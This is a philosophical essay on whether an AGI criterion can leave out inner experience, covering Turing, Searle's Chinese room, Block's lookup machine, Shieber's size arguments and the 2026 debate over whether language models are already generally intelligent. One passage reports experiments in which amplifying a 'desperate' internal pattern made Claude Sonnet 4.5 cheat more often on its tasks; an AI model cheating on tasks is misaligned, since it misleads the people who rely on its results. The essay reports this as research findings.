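The remedy is to count work as checkable if experts can judge it, even when a program cannot. Universities examine doctoral theses and journals review papers without an answer key, and outsiders can inspect the work and dispute the verdict. METR's staff design tests for a living, so they could tell that the proposed ones were useless. Expert judgement is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree, so a criterion that includes open-ended work will use fewer tasks and have wider margins of error than one that a computer can mark.

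## Can the criterion be stated without mentioning inner experience?

Even experts who can judge work that no program can mark cannot inspect another being's experiences. If a machine needed experiences to count as an AGI, testers could never fully establish that it qualified. Whether a criterion can leave experience out depends on how experience relates to intelligence, and people tend to confuse three claims about that relation.

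Three different claims link intelligence to experience. The meaning claim is that experience is part of what the word "intelligence" means. The causal claim is that nothing could perform well across many fields without experience. The evidence claim is that anything that behaves intelligently probably has experiences. Running a four-minute mile, for example, is defined only by distance and time. Everyone who has done it had lungs, and doing it is a good sign of healthy lungs, but the timekeeper doesn't check for them, and a robot could do it without any.

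| Claim | The same claim about lungs and a four-minute mile | Must an observable criterion deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning: experience is part of what "intelligence" means | Having lungs is part of what "a four-minute mile" means | Yes |
| Cause: general performance requires experience | Nobody could run one without lungs | No |
| Evidence: intelligent behaviour is a sign of experience | Running one is a sign of healthy lungs | No |

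Some philosophical accounts of intelligent action don't require experience. A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argues that intelligent action shows skill. An experienced painter and a child may make the same movements, but the painter makes them in order to achieve something. On this view, whether an AI system acts intelligently depends on whether it represents its steps as means to an end, and the commenter doesn't think we need to settle whether the system is conscious to find out. This would add a condition about mechanism to the criterion without adding one about experience.

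### Turing's oral examination

Turing found the objection from consciousness in a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. He thought no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused or misery about its mistakes.

Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Two people who held this view would each believe that they could think and the other could not. Instead of arguing about it forever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to give up this convention.

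Turing then suggested questioning the machine like a student in an oral examination, to find out whether it understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the machine about the first line of its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The machine explains that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine answers that people who speak of a winter's day mean a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call such answers "an easy contrivance", a phrase he thought referred to something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet.

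The examination answers only half of Jefferson's objection, because it can reveal whether the machine knows what it has written but not whether it felt anything while writing. Turing relied on the polite convention to deal with feelings, but people may have good reason to extend that convention to one another and not to machines. He was defending the statement that machines can think, however, and a machine can meet an AGI criterion without meeting that standard. The criterion concerns whether the machine can write a sonnet and discuss it intelligently. Jefferson concluded that no machine yet equals a brain, and one could agree with him and still call a machine an AGI. Turing did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he thought his question could be answered without solving the mystery.

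He also noticed that other objections were often disguised forms of this one. Critics had told him that a machine would never learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. This list mixes abilities with feelings. A tester can check whether a machine learns from experience, but not whether it enjoys strawberries. Turing considered any attempt to make a machine enjoy them "idiotic".

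### The Chinese room and "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument against inferring understanding from performance in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He attacked a position he called strong AI, which holds that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

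His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he did not.

Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he returns are the answers. In time, the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

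The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the core of the reasoning like this:

- If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
- Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
- So strong AI is false.

The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, he argued, but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

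This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, which some critics deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The replies would not give Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind that the program has created, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about that mind. Searle had already rejected an early form of this idea. He thought the only reason to believe in a second mind was that the right symbols came out, and whether the right symbols show understanding was the question in dispute. By that standard, he added, his stomach might understand things too, since digestion can also be described as information processing. The critics have found a real gap in his argument, but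 they haven't shown that the second mind exists.

Defining AGI by capabilities does not require settling this dispute. Searle stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so his argument cannot show that a machine would fail any test. If it succeeds, it shows that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the results. Anyone who defines AGI as a machine that understands would then need to know more than the machine's program and scores, perhaps something about its physical causes. Searle allowed for capacity without understanding. He wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain.

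A system could therefore qualify as strong AI or as AGI without qualifying as both. If Schank's program had really understood its restaurant stories, it would have been strong AI, even though it could do almost nothing else. A room with equally good rules for law, medicine and every other subject would be an AGI by its capabilities, but by Searle's reasoning it would understand nothing.

Morris and colleagues include strong AI in their survey of AGI definitions under the label "Systems Possessing Consciousness", but the sentence they quote from Searle is about understanding and other cognitive states. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1980 argument doesn't directly support that change. One could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as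 a dog without understanding language. So even if the Chinese room argument succeeded, it would not prove the meaning claim.

### Checking the definitions for hidden experience

Morris and colleagues explicitly leave consciousness out of their definition, but other lists of abilities contain words that suggest an inner life. Removing these words requires replacing each one with a test and checking whether the test misses anything that matters.

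Burnell and colleagues define attention as the ability to focus cognitive resources on part of what is going on. A tester could ask a system to find refund requests in a stream of customer messages, add more and more irrelevant messages, and count the requests it misses. One message could report a gas leak, to see whether the system notices something important that nobody told it to look for. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) quotes William James's classic description of attention, in which the mind takes hold of one object "in clear and vivid form". The test can leave out the vividness without missing any part of the ability, and Juliani and colleagues note that attention and awareness can occur separately even in people. A system with enough computing power might also pass, and report the gas leak, by examining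 every message thoroughly instead of selecting any, though it would then lack a mechanism that people have.

Most of what Burnell and colleagues list under metacognition is observable performance, though the word suggests introspection. One part is knowing how likely one's answers are to be right. Suppose two systems each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first states 70% confidence in every answer. The second states 80% confidence in 80 answers, of which 64 are right, and 30% in the other 20, of which 6 are right. Both are well calibrated, but only the second system's confidence levels help identify which questions to pass to someone else. A tester can measure this difference, and can also check whether a system responds to low confidence by correcting its work or asking for help.

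This test doesn't measure the unease a person may feel when unsure. It also doesn't show whether the system learned about its weaknesses through introspection or from published results. Burnell and colleagues don't require introspection, since they allow that knowledge of one's own abilities might be just a special case of knowledge of the world.

Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel, does refer to experience, but only other people's. A system could read about a woman whose friends have secretly planned a party for her, then predict where she will go after work and how she will feel when she opens the door. Reports from people who have been in that position would supply the right answers. The system need not feel surprise to pass, just as a doctor can tell that a burn hurts without having one. The test leaves out sympathy, in the sense of sharing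 a feeling, which would matter to anyone who wants the machine as a friend. Lacking sympathy would affect problem solving only if it made the system worse at predicting feelings, and then its score would be lower.

The "self-understanding" in the 2007 definition of AGI can be tested if it means knowledge about oneself. Turing had already described what that might involve, writing that a machine can be its own subject matter when it helps to write its own programs or predicts the effects of changes to its own structure. A tester could tell a system that it is about to lose its calculator and half its memory, ask which tasks it will then fail, make the changes, and compare its predictions with the results. This test leaves out any sense of being someone, but the rest of the definition, which covers self-control, problem solving and learning, doesn't need one either.

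"Thought generation" is the most awkward item. Burnell and colleagues list it next to the generation of text, speech and action, and define it as producing internal thoughts that can guide decisions. They admit that such thoughts may be "difficult or impossible to evaluate", but include the item because conscious thought is critical to human problem solving and because, they say, there is good evidence of its value in AI systems. The evidence they cite comes from developers' reports on their own models, which can show that a model gives better answers if it works through a problem first, but not that any of the working was conscious.

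Testers could still measure some effects of thinking. They could compare a system's scores with and without time to work silently, or ask it about an intermediate step it must have taken. Someone who has multiplied 17 by 24 in their head can often report reaching 340 and 68 first. However, the scores for reasoning and problem solving already include the benefits of thinking. A system that reached equally good answers without a separate stage of thought would lose marks for thought generation only because of how it worked, whereas Burnell and colleagues set out to assess what systems accomplish. Thought generation could therefore be dropped from the scores without leaving out any ability.

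The framework refers to mechanism more often than to experience. Burnell and colleagues write, for example, that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning. A tester who sees only the answers can't rule out pattern matching directly, and can only make it less likely to succeed by choosing unfamiliar problems.

### The case that consciousness serves general ability

Experience could still matter for building an AGI even if the definition leaves it out, because the causal claim could still be true. Juliani and colleagues examine what consciousness might be for and distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information a person can use in reasoning, speech and action. In some experiments, people see more than they can report, and Block concludes that they experience more than they can access.

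Juliani and colleagues review three theories of conscious access, the best known of which is global workspace theory. It describes the mind as a collection of specialised modules, such as those for vision, hearing and movement, that work at the same time and share a workspace with limited capacity. Information from the modules competes to enter the workspace, and whatever gets in becomes available to all of them. For example, if someone talking on the phone smells smoke and the smell reaches the workspace, it can interrupt the conversation, bring back the memory of a pan on the stove and send the person to the kitchen. A system organised like this can use information from one field to solve a problem in another, which is a large part of being general.

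Information generation theory links consciousness to the ability to imagine coherent sequences of events. Attention schema theory links it to the brain's model of its own attention, which helps to redirect attention in unfamiliar situations. Juliani and colleagues find that both theories, along with global workspace theory, connect conscious access with learning new skills across domains, which is intelligence in Chollet's sense. They suggest combining the three theories in a machine that could imagine itself taking part in past or future events, an ability called mental time travel. Many existing systems only replay stored experiences, which helps much less in unfamiliar situations.

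They limit their conclusion to access consciousness. They argue that phenomenal consciousness cannot have a role in behaviour, because one can imagine a being that acts exactly like a person and experiences nothing. This inference is too quick, since one can also imagine a car that runs without an engine, and that doesn't show that engines do nothing. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) interprets global workspace theory as covering both kinds of consciousness, so that information becomes phenomenally conscious by entering the workspace. On that interpretation, engineers who built a workspace purely to improve performance would also produce experience.

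A broader survey of theories, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), supports a similar view. Its co-authors include Legg and Hutter, who devised the universal measure of intelligence. The paper treats consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, because consciousness is about "being" and intelligence about "doing". But it notes that the animals people most confidently consider conscious, such as mammals and birds, are also among the most adaptable. It also finds that many supposed signs of consciousness, including models of the world, models of oneself and monitoring of one's own thinking, should make a system more general.

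Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from animals is partly circular, since people judge an animal's consciousness partly by how clever it seems. Brain anatomy and reactions to anaesthetics offer separate evidence, however. A second weakness is that all these animals share an evolutionary history, so consciousness and intelligence might go together in them for reasons that don't apply to machines.

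Chandaria and colleagues also discuss experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers found internal patterns corresponding to emotions. The researchers had the model write stories about characters with particular emotions and recorded its internal activity. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more often on its tasks, and when they strengthened the "calm" pattern, it cheated less often. The experiments show that something that works a little like an emotion can change how a model solves problems, but not whether the model feels anything. The model learned these patterns from human writing, and Chandaria and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the patterns do more than imitate human psychology.

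### The case that the two come apart

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, another co-author of that survey, doubts that the right computation would be enough for consciousness. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes his position as biological naturalism, the view that life is necessary for consciousness. Many theorists hold that the brain perceives by constantly predicting its own sensory input. A computer could make similar predictions, but Seth argues that in living things this process depends on its material and is continuous with the way cells keep themselves alive. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), computational functionalists hold that the right organisation would produce consciousness in any material, while Seth questions whether anyone can separate the relevant functions from the biological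 processes behind them.

If Seth is right, a computer without a metabolism could keep getting better at solving problems without ever having an experience. This removes one reason to expect that such a computer would have experiences if it reached human generality, though it does not show that the computer could get that far.

An argument from evolution addresses the causal claim more directly. In *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) start from early animals that could only react, so they fled a threat at once. Mammals later became able to imagine several possible futures and choose among them. But their brains use some of the same circuits for imagining a scene as for seeing one, and the old reflexes are still connected to those circuits. An animal that imagined a predator at the water hole might therefore flee as if it were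 real. To plan at all, the animal has to tell the present from what it remembers or imagines, an ability Sritriratanarak and Garcia call experiential awareness. A machine can be built to plan without the old reflexes, so it doesn't need this protection. They conclude that a machine could have any level of intelligence without experiential awareness.

Their definition makes this conclusion weaker than it sounds. They take no position on whether experiential awareness feels like anything, so the argument is strictly about keeping track of what is real. A machine that plans also has to do that, or it might tell a customer that it had sent a refund when it had only considered sending one. It could avoid this by storing its plans and records separately. The argument makes it plausible that machines don't need experience for one job it may do in mammals, though experience might have other jobs.

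*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends nearly the opposite view. It grants that language models can reason, compose and translate, often as well as competent people, but maintains that computation alone cannot reproduce human intelligence in every area of life, because a human being is an embodied, mortal creature to whom the world matters. This could be a prediction that computers will keep failing at some tasks, which testers could look for. If it means that a computer would lack full intelligence even if it succeeded at all of those tasks, because nothing mattered to it, then it is a version of the meaning claim.

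### Why the criterion should still leave it out

Imagine that a digital computer one day meets a broad observable criterion. The following three statements could not then all be true:

- Nothing can perform at that level without experience.
- No digital computer has experience.
- This digital computer performs at that level.

Someone who thinks that a workspace produces experience could reject the second statement, and someone who shares Seth's doubts about computers could reject the first. They would disagree about consciousness, but they could still agree from the same results that the third was true.

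That agreement is possible only if the criterion doesn't mention experience. Otherwise, someone certain that computers have no experiences could reject every candidate, no matter how well it performed, and no result could count against the causal claim that general intelligence requires experience. People who believe that claim therefore have their own reason to keep experience out of the definition. They think experience is a means of reaching the standard, as lungs are a means of running a fast mile, so a machine without it should fall short on the tests.

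The criterion can be stated without mentioning inner experience. A system meets it by reaching a given level of performance, relative to a given group of people, on a given range of tasks under given conditions. Existing definitions need only two small changes to fit this statement: reading "self-understanding" as knowledge about oneself, and no longer scoring thoughts separately from their results.

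### What a pass would reveal about experience

A system that met the criterion might or might not have experiences. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that shows how much the answer depends on one's theory of consciousness. They describe a system at five levels: its behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of its hardware, the way it maintains itself as an organism, and its interaction with its surroundings. The model's user decides how likely each level is to be the one that matters and how strong the evidence is at each. The overall probability of consciousness is a weighted average across the levels.

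A simplified version with two levels shows the effect. Suppose the evidence gives a language model an 80% chance of being conscious if computation is what matters, and a 1% chance if being a living organism is what matters. Someone who is 90% sure that computation is what matters gets an overall probability of about 72%, while someone who is 90% sure that being a living organism is what matters gets about 9% from the same evidence.

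In the full model, the illustrative estimates for current language models range from 0.005 to 0.793, depending on the user's theories and reading of the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not a measurement. Test scores would mostly add evidence about behaviour, which the model weights less than evidence about a system's inner organisation. High scores might still raise the probability indirectly if the system needed a workspace or a model of itself to achieve them, but only under theories that link those features to experience.

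*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* concludes that high confidence about whether AI systems can be conscious is hard to justify. Failing the criterion wouldn't show that a system lacks consciousness, since a dog would fail it badly and few people doubt that dogs feel pain.

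## Could a system pass every test and still not be intelligent?

Even if the criterion leaves out experience, some people still think behaviour is not enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described a machine that could hold any conversation as sensibly as a person but, he argued, had no intelligence. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, as Shieber notes, but Block developed the argument in full and answered many objections.

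### A machine that looks up its replies

Block began by making the behavioural standard as strong as he could. Human judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he removed them from the test and supposed that someone could define a "sensible" reply. Intelligent people may be paralysed, or may prefer to seem stupid, so he required only the capacity to reply. By this standard, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

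He then designed a machine to meet it. A person can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Suppose a large team writes down every such conversation in which at least one party's replies make sense. To keep those replies in character, the team writes what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine does the same with all three lines, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

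The machine meets the standard, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board. The man plays brilliantly, but his moves are no evidence that he has any talent for chess.

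Block thought the argument applied to more than conversation. If the eyes sent the brain a series of dot pictures, like newspaper photographs, only a finite number of series would be possible in a given time. Programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable action for each. The resulting robot would act as sensibly as a person in every situation, so it would also pass tests based on paid work.

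### An objection about mechanism

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and he denies that the machine has it because its information processing is too simple. His objection does not depend on whether the machine feels anything, so it would not apply to a machine that worked out its replies by reasoning but had no experiences. The objection is also narrower than Searle's Chinese room argument, which was directed at every program. Block believes that some systems that only manipulate symbols would be intelligent.

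Block does not require a machine to work like a human brain. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and make films they enjoy. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. His argument excludes one kind of process, and he admits he cannot say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence needs. He thinks he doesn't have to, just as one can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

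*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that this shows in how it uses language rather than in its inner processes. Block stipulated that the machine's answers were as good as a person's, so any difference in language use would have to lie in something else people do with words, such as acting on what they hear, which Block's robot is also meant to do.

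### How big would the machine be?

Block supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he called "utterly arbitrary", and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. This gives a rough estimate of (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations.

A less arbitrary estimate uses the information content of English, which is about one bit per character because the preceding text makes most characters easy to guess. There are therefore about 2^1000, or 10^301, possible chats of 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole conversation, the machine would need about 10^221 universes.

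Block also described a smaller version, which stores conversations as a branching tree with only one reply to each remark, so that only the questioner's remarks add branches. If the questioner types 500 of the 1,000 characters, the tree has about 2^500 branches, or 3 × 10^150, and would still need some 10^70 universes.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a lookup machine of a given size could sustain a conversation. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits. Every row of the table below except the first assumes that the machine stores one bit in each Planck volume, the smallest region that could conceivably hold one. Shieber calls this density a gross overestimate.

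| Size of the lookup machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| One mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at the extreme density | 23.1 seconds |
| The Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| The universe | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |

The times hardly grow because each extra second of conversation multiplies the required storage by about 100,000. The largest machines would also be too slow, since a signal would take billions of years to cross a memory the size of the universe. When Shieber required the machine to fetch its answers during the conversation, the limit fell to about 27 seconds.

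The same arithmetic shows that a language model is not a lookup machine of this kind. A model with a trillion adjustable values of 16 bits each stores about 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A table of conversations that size could cover only about the first 44 characters. The models that passed the Turing test conversed for up to 15 minutes, so they must produce their replies in some other way, even if they have memorised a lot of text.

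### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. Shieber agrees that logical possibility is enough to refute the claim that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent.

The claim that such behaviour is good evidence of intelligence still stands. Shieber quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett denies that Turing was a behaviourist. He thinks Turing made the ordinary scientific assumption that thinking must have observable effects. He compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went in.

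A test samples only a few conversations, though, so a system might pass by luck. Shieber answers this with a dartboard analogy. If 100 darts are thrown at random at a board and 75 land in its red region, that region is very unlikely to cover less than half of the board. Similarly, suppose that a system has a general capacity if it can handle at least half of all possible conversations, and that it passes if it handles three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random. The chance that a system without the capacity passes is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

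Together these two arguments make a strong case, because random sampling shows that the system could handle a large share of all conversations, and the size calculation shows that it could not have memorised them. The case fails if the tester keeps to subjects that the system's makers have prepared. Someone who only reads the transcript can't tell whether this happened, so Shieber argues that a test of this kind convinces only the person who asked the questions. He also notes that he has answered only Block, and that another argument might still show that passing is not enough.

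### Adding a limit to the criterion

At a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested amending the definition in a way that excludes the lookup machine. A system would be intelligent if it could respond sensibly without an exponential search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources required.

Block thought the amendment gave him what he wanted, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. But he also thought it faced a dilemma. If the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because human brains may only postpone it. If postponing it for long enough is sufficient, a lookup machine with clever tricks for saving memory might qualify too. He also doubted that the amendment would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer might imitate someone by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body, which would mean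 solving the same equations over and over, without any explosion. Block thought such a computer was arguably not intelligent, though he admitted his case was incomplete. According to Shieber, he later said that this part of the paper went too far.

Block is right that the amendment refers to mechanism. That would trouble a behaviourist, but an AGI criterion can include a condition on mechanism as long as outsiders can check it, and they can check this one without opening the machine. Shieber points out that a limit on storage is equivalent to a minimum length for the test. If testers know that a system is smaller than the Earth, a half-minute conversation on unrestricted subjects is already too long for the system to have stored its replies in a table.

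Limits on data or energy would also exclude the lookup machine, which needs an astronomical amount of both, but they are harder to set. Today's models need far more text than people do, and probably far more energy, so a limit at the human level would exclude them for reasons unrelated to Block's objection. Such a limit makes sense for someone who, like Chollet, values efficient learning for its own sake. A very generous limit on size is enough to exclude memorised conversations.

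### The case that general intelligence has already arrived

Whether behaviour is good evidence of intelligence became a practical question in February 2026, when *Nature* published the comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). In it, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued that current language models are generally intelligent. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do.

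The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the possible explanations of some evidence and accepting the one that accounts for it best. People infer that others understand from their conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues write, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," and they think the same kind of evidence should count in the same way for machines.

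Johnson, who described the comment for UC San Diego, sets out the three levels of evidence it uses:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had reached the first two levels. They didn't require the third, since hardly any people reach it. For the same reason, they didn't require a system to be perfect or to master every subject. They also didn't require it to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but added that people can recognise clear cases without one.

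They also answer a series of objections. Some of the answers are better than others.

| Objection to calling models intelligent | Answer from Chen and colleagues | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | Having one only means being able to predict what would happen if things were different | Whether good predictions show understanding |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when asked can still be intelligent | Whether a system that never sets goals can do almost all human cognitive tasks |
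| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio | Whether general ability requires learning from the results of one's actions |
| They need too much data | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year | How long each would take to learn another game |
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too | Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong |

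The chess answer is right about skill at chess, but on Chollet's account general intelligence is largely how quickly one learns something new. The answer about bodies has a different weakness. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what people can do, then accuse critics of "anthropocentric bias" for mentioning things that people do with their bodies. They could fix this by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as the cognitive frameworks do. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a related slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", but argues that the question itself is the larger problem.

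### Similar answers from different processes

The main reply came from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. Marcus gives the longer version of their case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues mistake success on tasks for intelligence and have weakened the original meaning of AGI, which required flexible competence in new situations. They say psychologists learned long ago that quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

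In one comparison, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their ratings often agreed, but they used different criteria. When the evidence about a source was sparse or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict. The models tended to give a confident verdict even when the material included a warning that the evidence was uncertain.

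This weakness should worry anyone who relies on a model's judgement, but the researchers found it by observing behaviour. People and models gave similar ratings but stated different levels of confidence, so a test that scored confidence as well as ratings would have told them apart. The pigeons' limits would also show in their behaviour once someone gave them a different kind of problem. Both examples are good reasons to test more widely, but neither shows a system that behaves intelligently in every respect and still lacks intelligence. Such a system would have to be something like Block's machine, and Block held that a difference in processing alone does not prove that a system lacks intelligence. The critics would have to show that a model's processing is too poor for intelligence, as well as different from a person's.

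The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, makes a better objection to the inference. He agrees that people infer intelligence from behaviour by looking for the best explanation, but says such an inference should use all the available information. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitation fruit. Engineers have likewise spent years making machines that produce human-sounding text, so Maudlin thinks it is rational, not biased, to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person.

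Maudlin is right that the standard of evidence should be higher, and Chen and colleagues are too quick to treat any difference in standards as unfair. But a higher standard is a reason to use harder tests, and a system could pass them, just as a shopper who is suspicious of a fruit can cut it open or plant its seeds to see whether they grow. Maudlin would not accept any amount of output as sufficient. He says language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

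### What intelligence is and how we detect it

The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the argument rests on a confusion between what intelligence is and how we detect it. An example from Shieber helps explain why people disagree about this. A boy can fake a cold to miss school, because a cold is an infection and the coughing is only a symptom. Nobody could fake fluent Italian through an hour of perfect conversation, because speaking like that is what being fluent means. Feser's objection has force if intelligence, like a cold, is something hidden that behaviour only suggests.

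An inference to the best explanation can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence without equating the two. A doctor who diagnoses a cold from a cough knows that the cough is not the infection. Most of what Chen and colleagues say is consistent with this, since they describe evidence that accumulates. In their answer about world models, however, they say that having such a model requires "only" the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, which equates the behaviour with the model itself. Feser's distinction counts against that answer, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on it.

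In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection to comparing models with people. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes that an observer judges by their outputs. Vannacci says that only the human mind is a black box. People derived the concept of intelligence from human minds, which they don't yet fully understand, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In Vannacci's view, this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to invoke intelligence as well. Establishing AGI would require cognitive behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully account for.

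The philosophers James Moor and Douglas Stalker had a similar argument in 1978. As Shieber recounts it, Moor proposed that intelligence best explains success in the Turing test, and Stalker answered that a computational procedure explains it better. Both explanations can be true. A child who multiplies correctly by following a procedure really can multiply. A mechanism rules out intelligence only if it is the wrong kind, such as looking up answers that somebody else wrote.

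Vannacci's condition would also have an odd result. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells, people would fail the condition, though they would be no less intelligent than before. And "next-token prediction" describes the form of a model's output, much as "moving a pen" describes a mathematician's, but it doesn't explain why the model writes one proof and not another. Vannacci allows that the models' complexity makes it difficult to retrace the steps behind an output. Johnson reports that Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, goes further and says that "we do not understand why we were successful". The asymmetry between people and models is real, but smaller than Vannacci suggests.

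### What the proofs of autumn 2026 change

When Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote, the best mathematical evidence was proofs of a handful of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They dismissed this evidence, citing the mathematician Terence Tao to argue that the proofs mainly showed an ability to search and recombine existing techniques quickly. They added that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

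By the end of November, that description of the evidence was out of date. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture that same month. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. In November, an AI-generated proof established that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and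 Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026). A mathematician working with Claude also resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Specialists had worked on some of these problems for decades, and on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, so obscurity can't explain why they were open.

The proofs also rule out simple retrieval. An unsolved problem is the strictest held-out test, because even the tester doesn't have the answer. Block's machine can print a proof only if one of its programmers has already written it, and none had written these. Block noted that such a table could in principle arise by cosmic accident, but nobody would offer that as the best explanation. The matrix result is especially hard to explain as repetition, because it contradicted what many experts believed.

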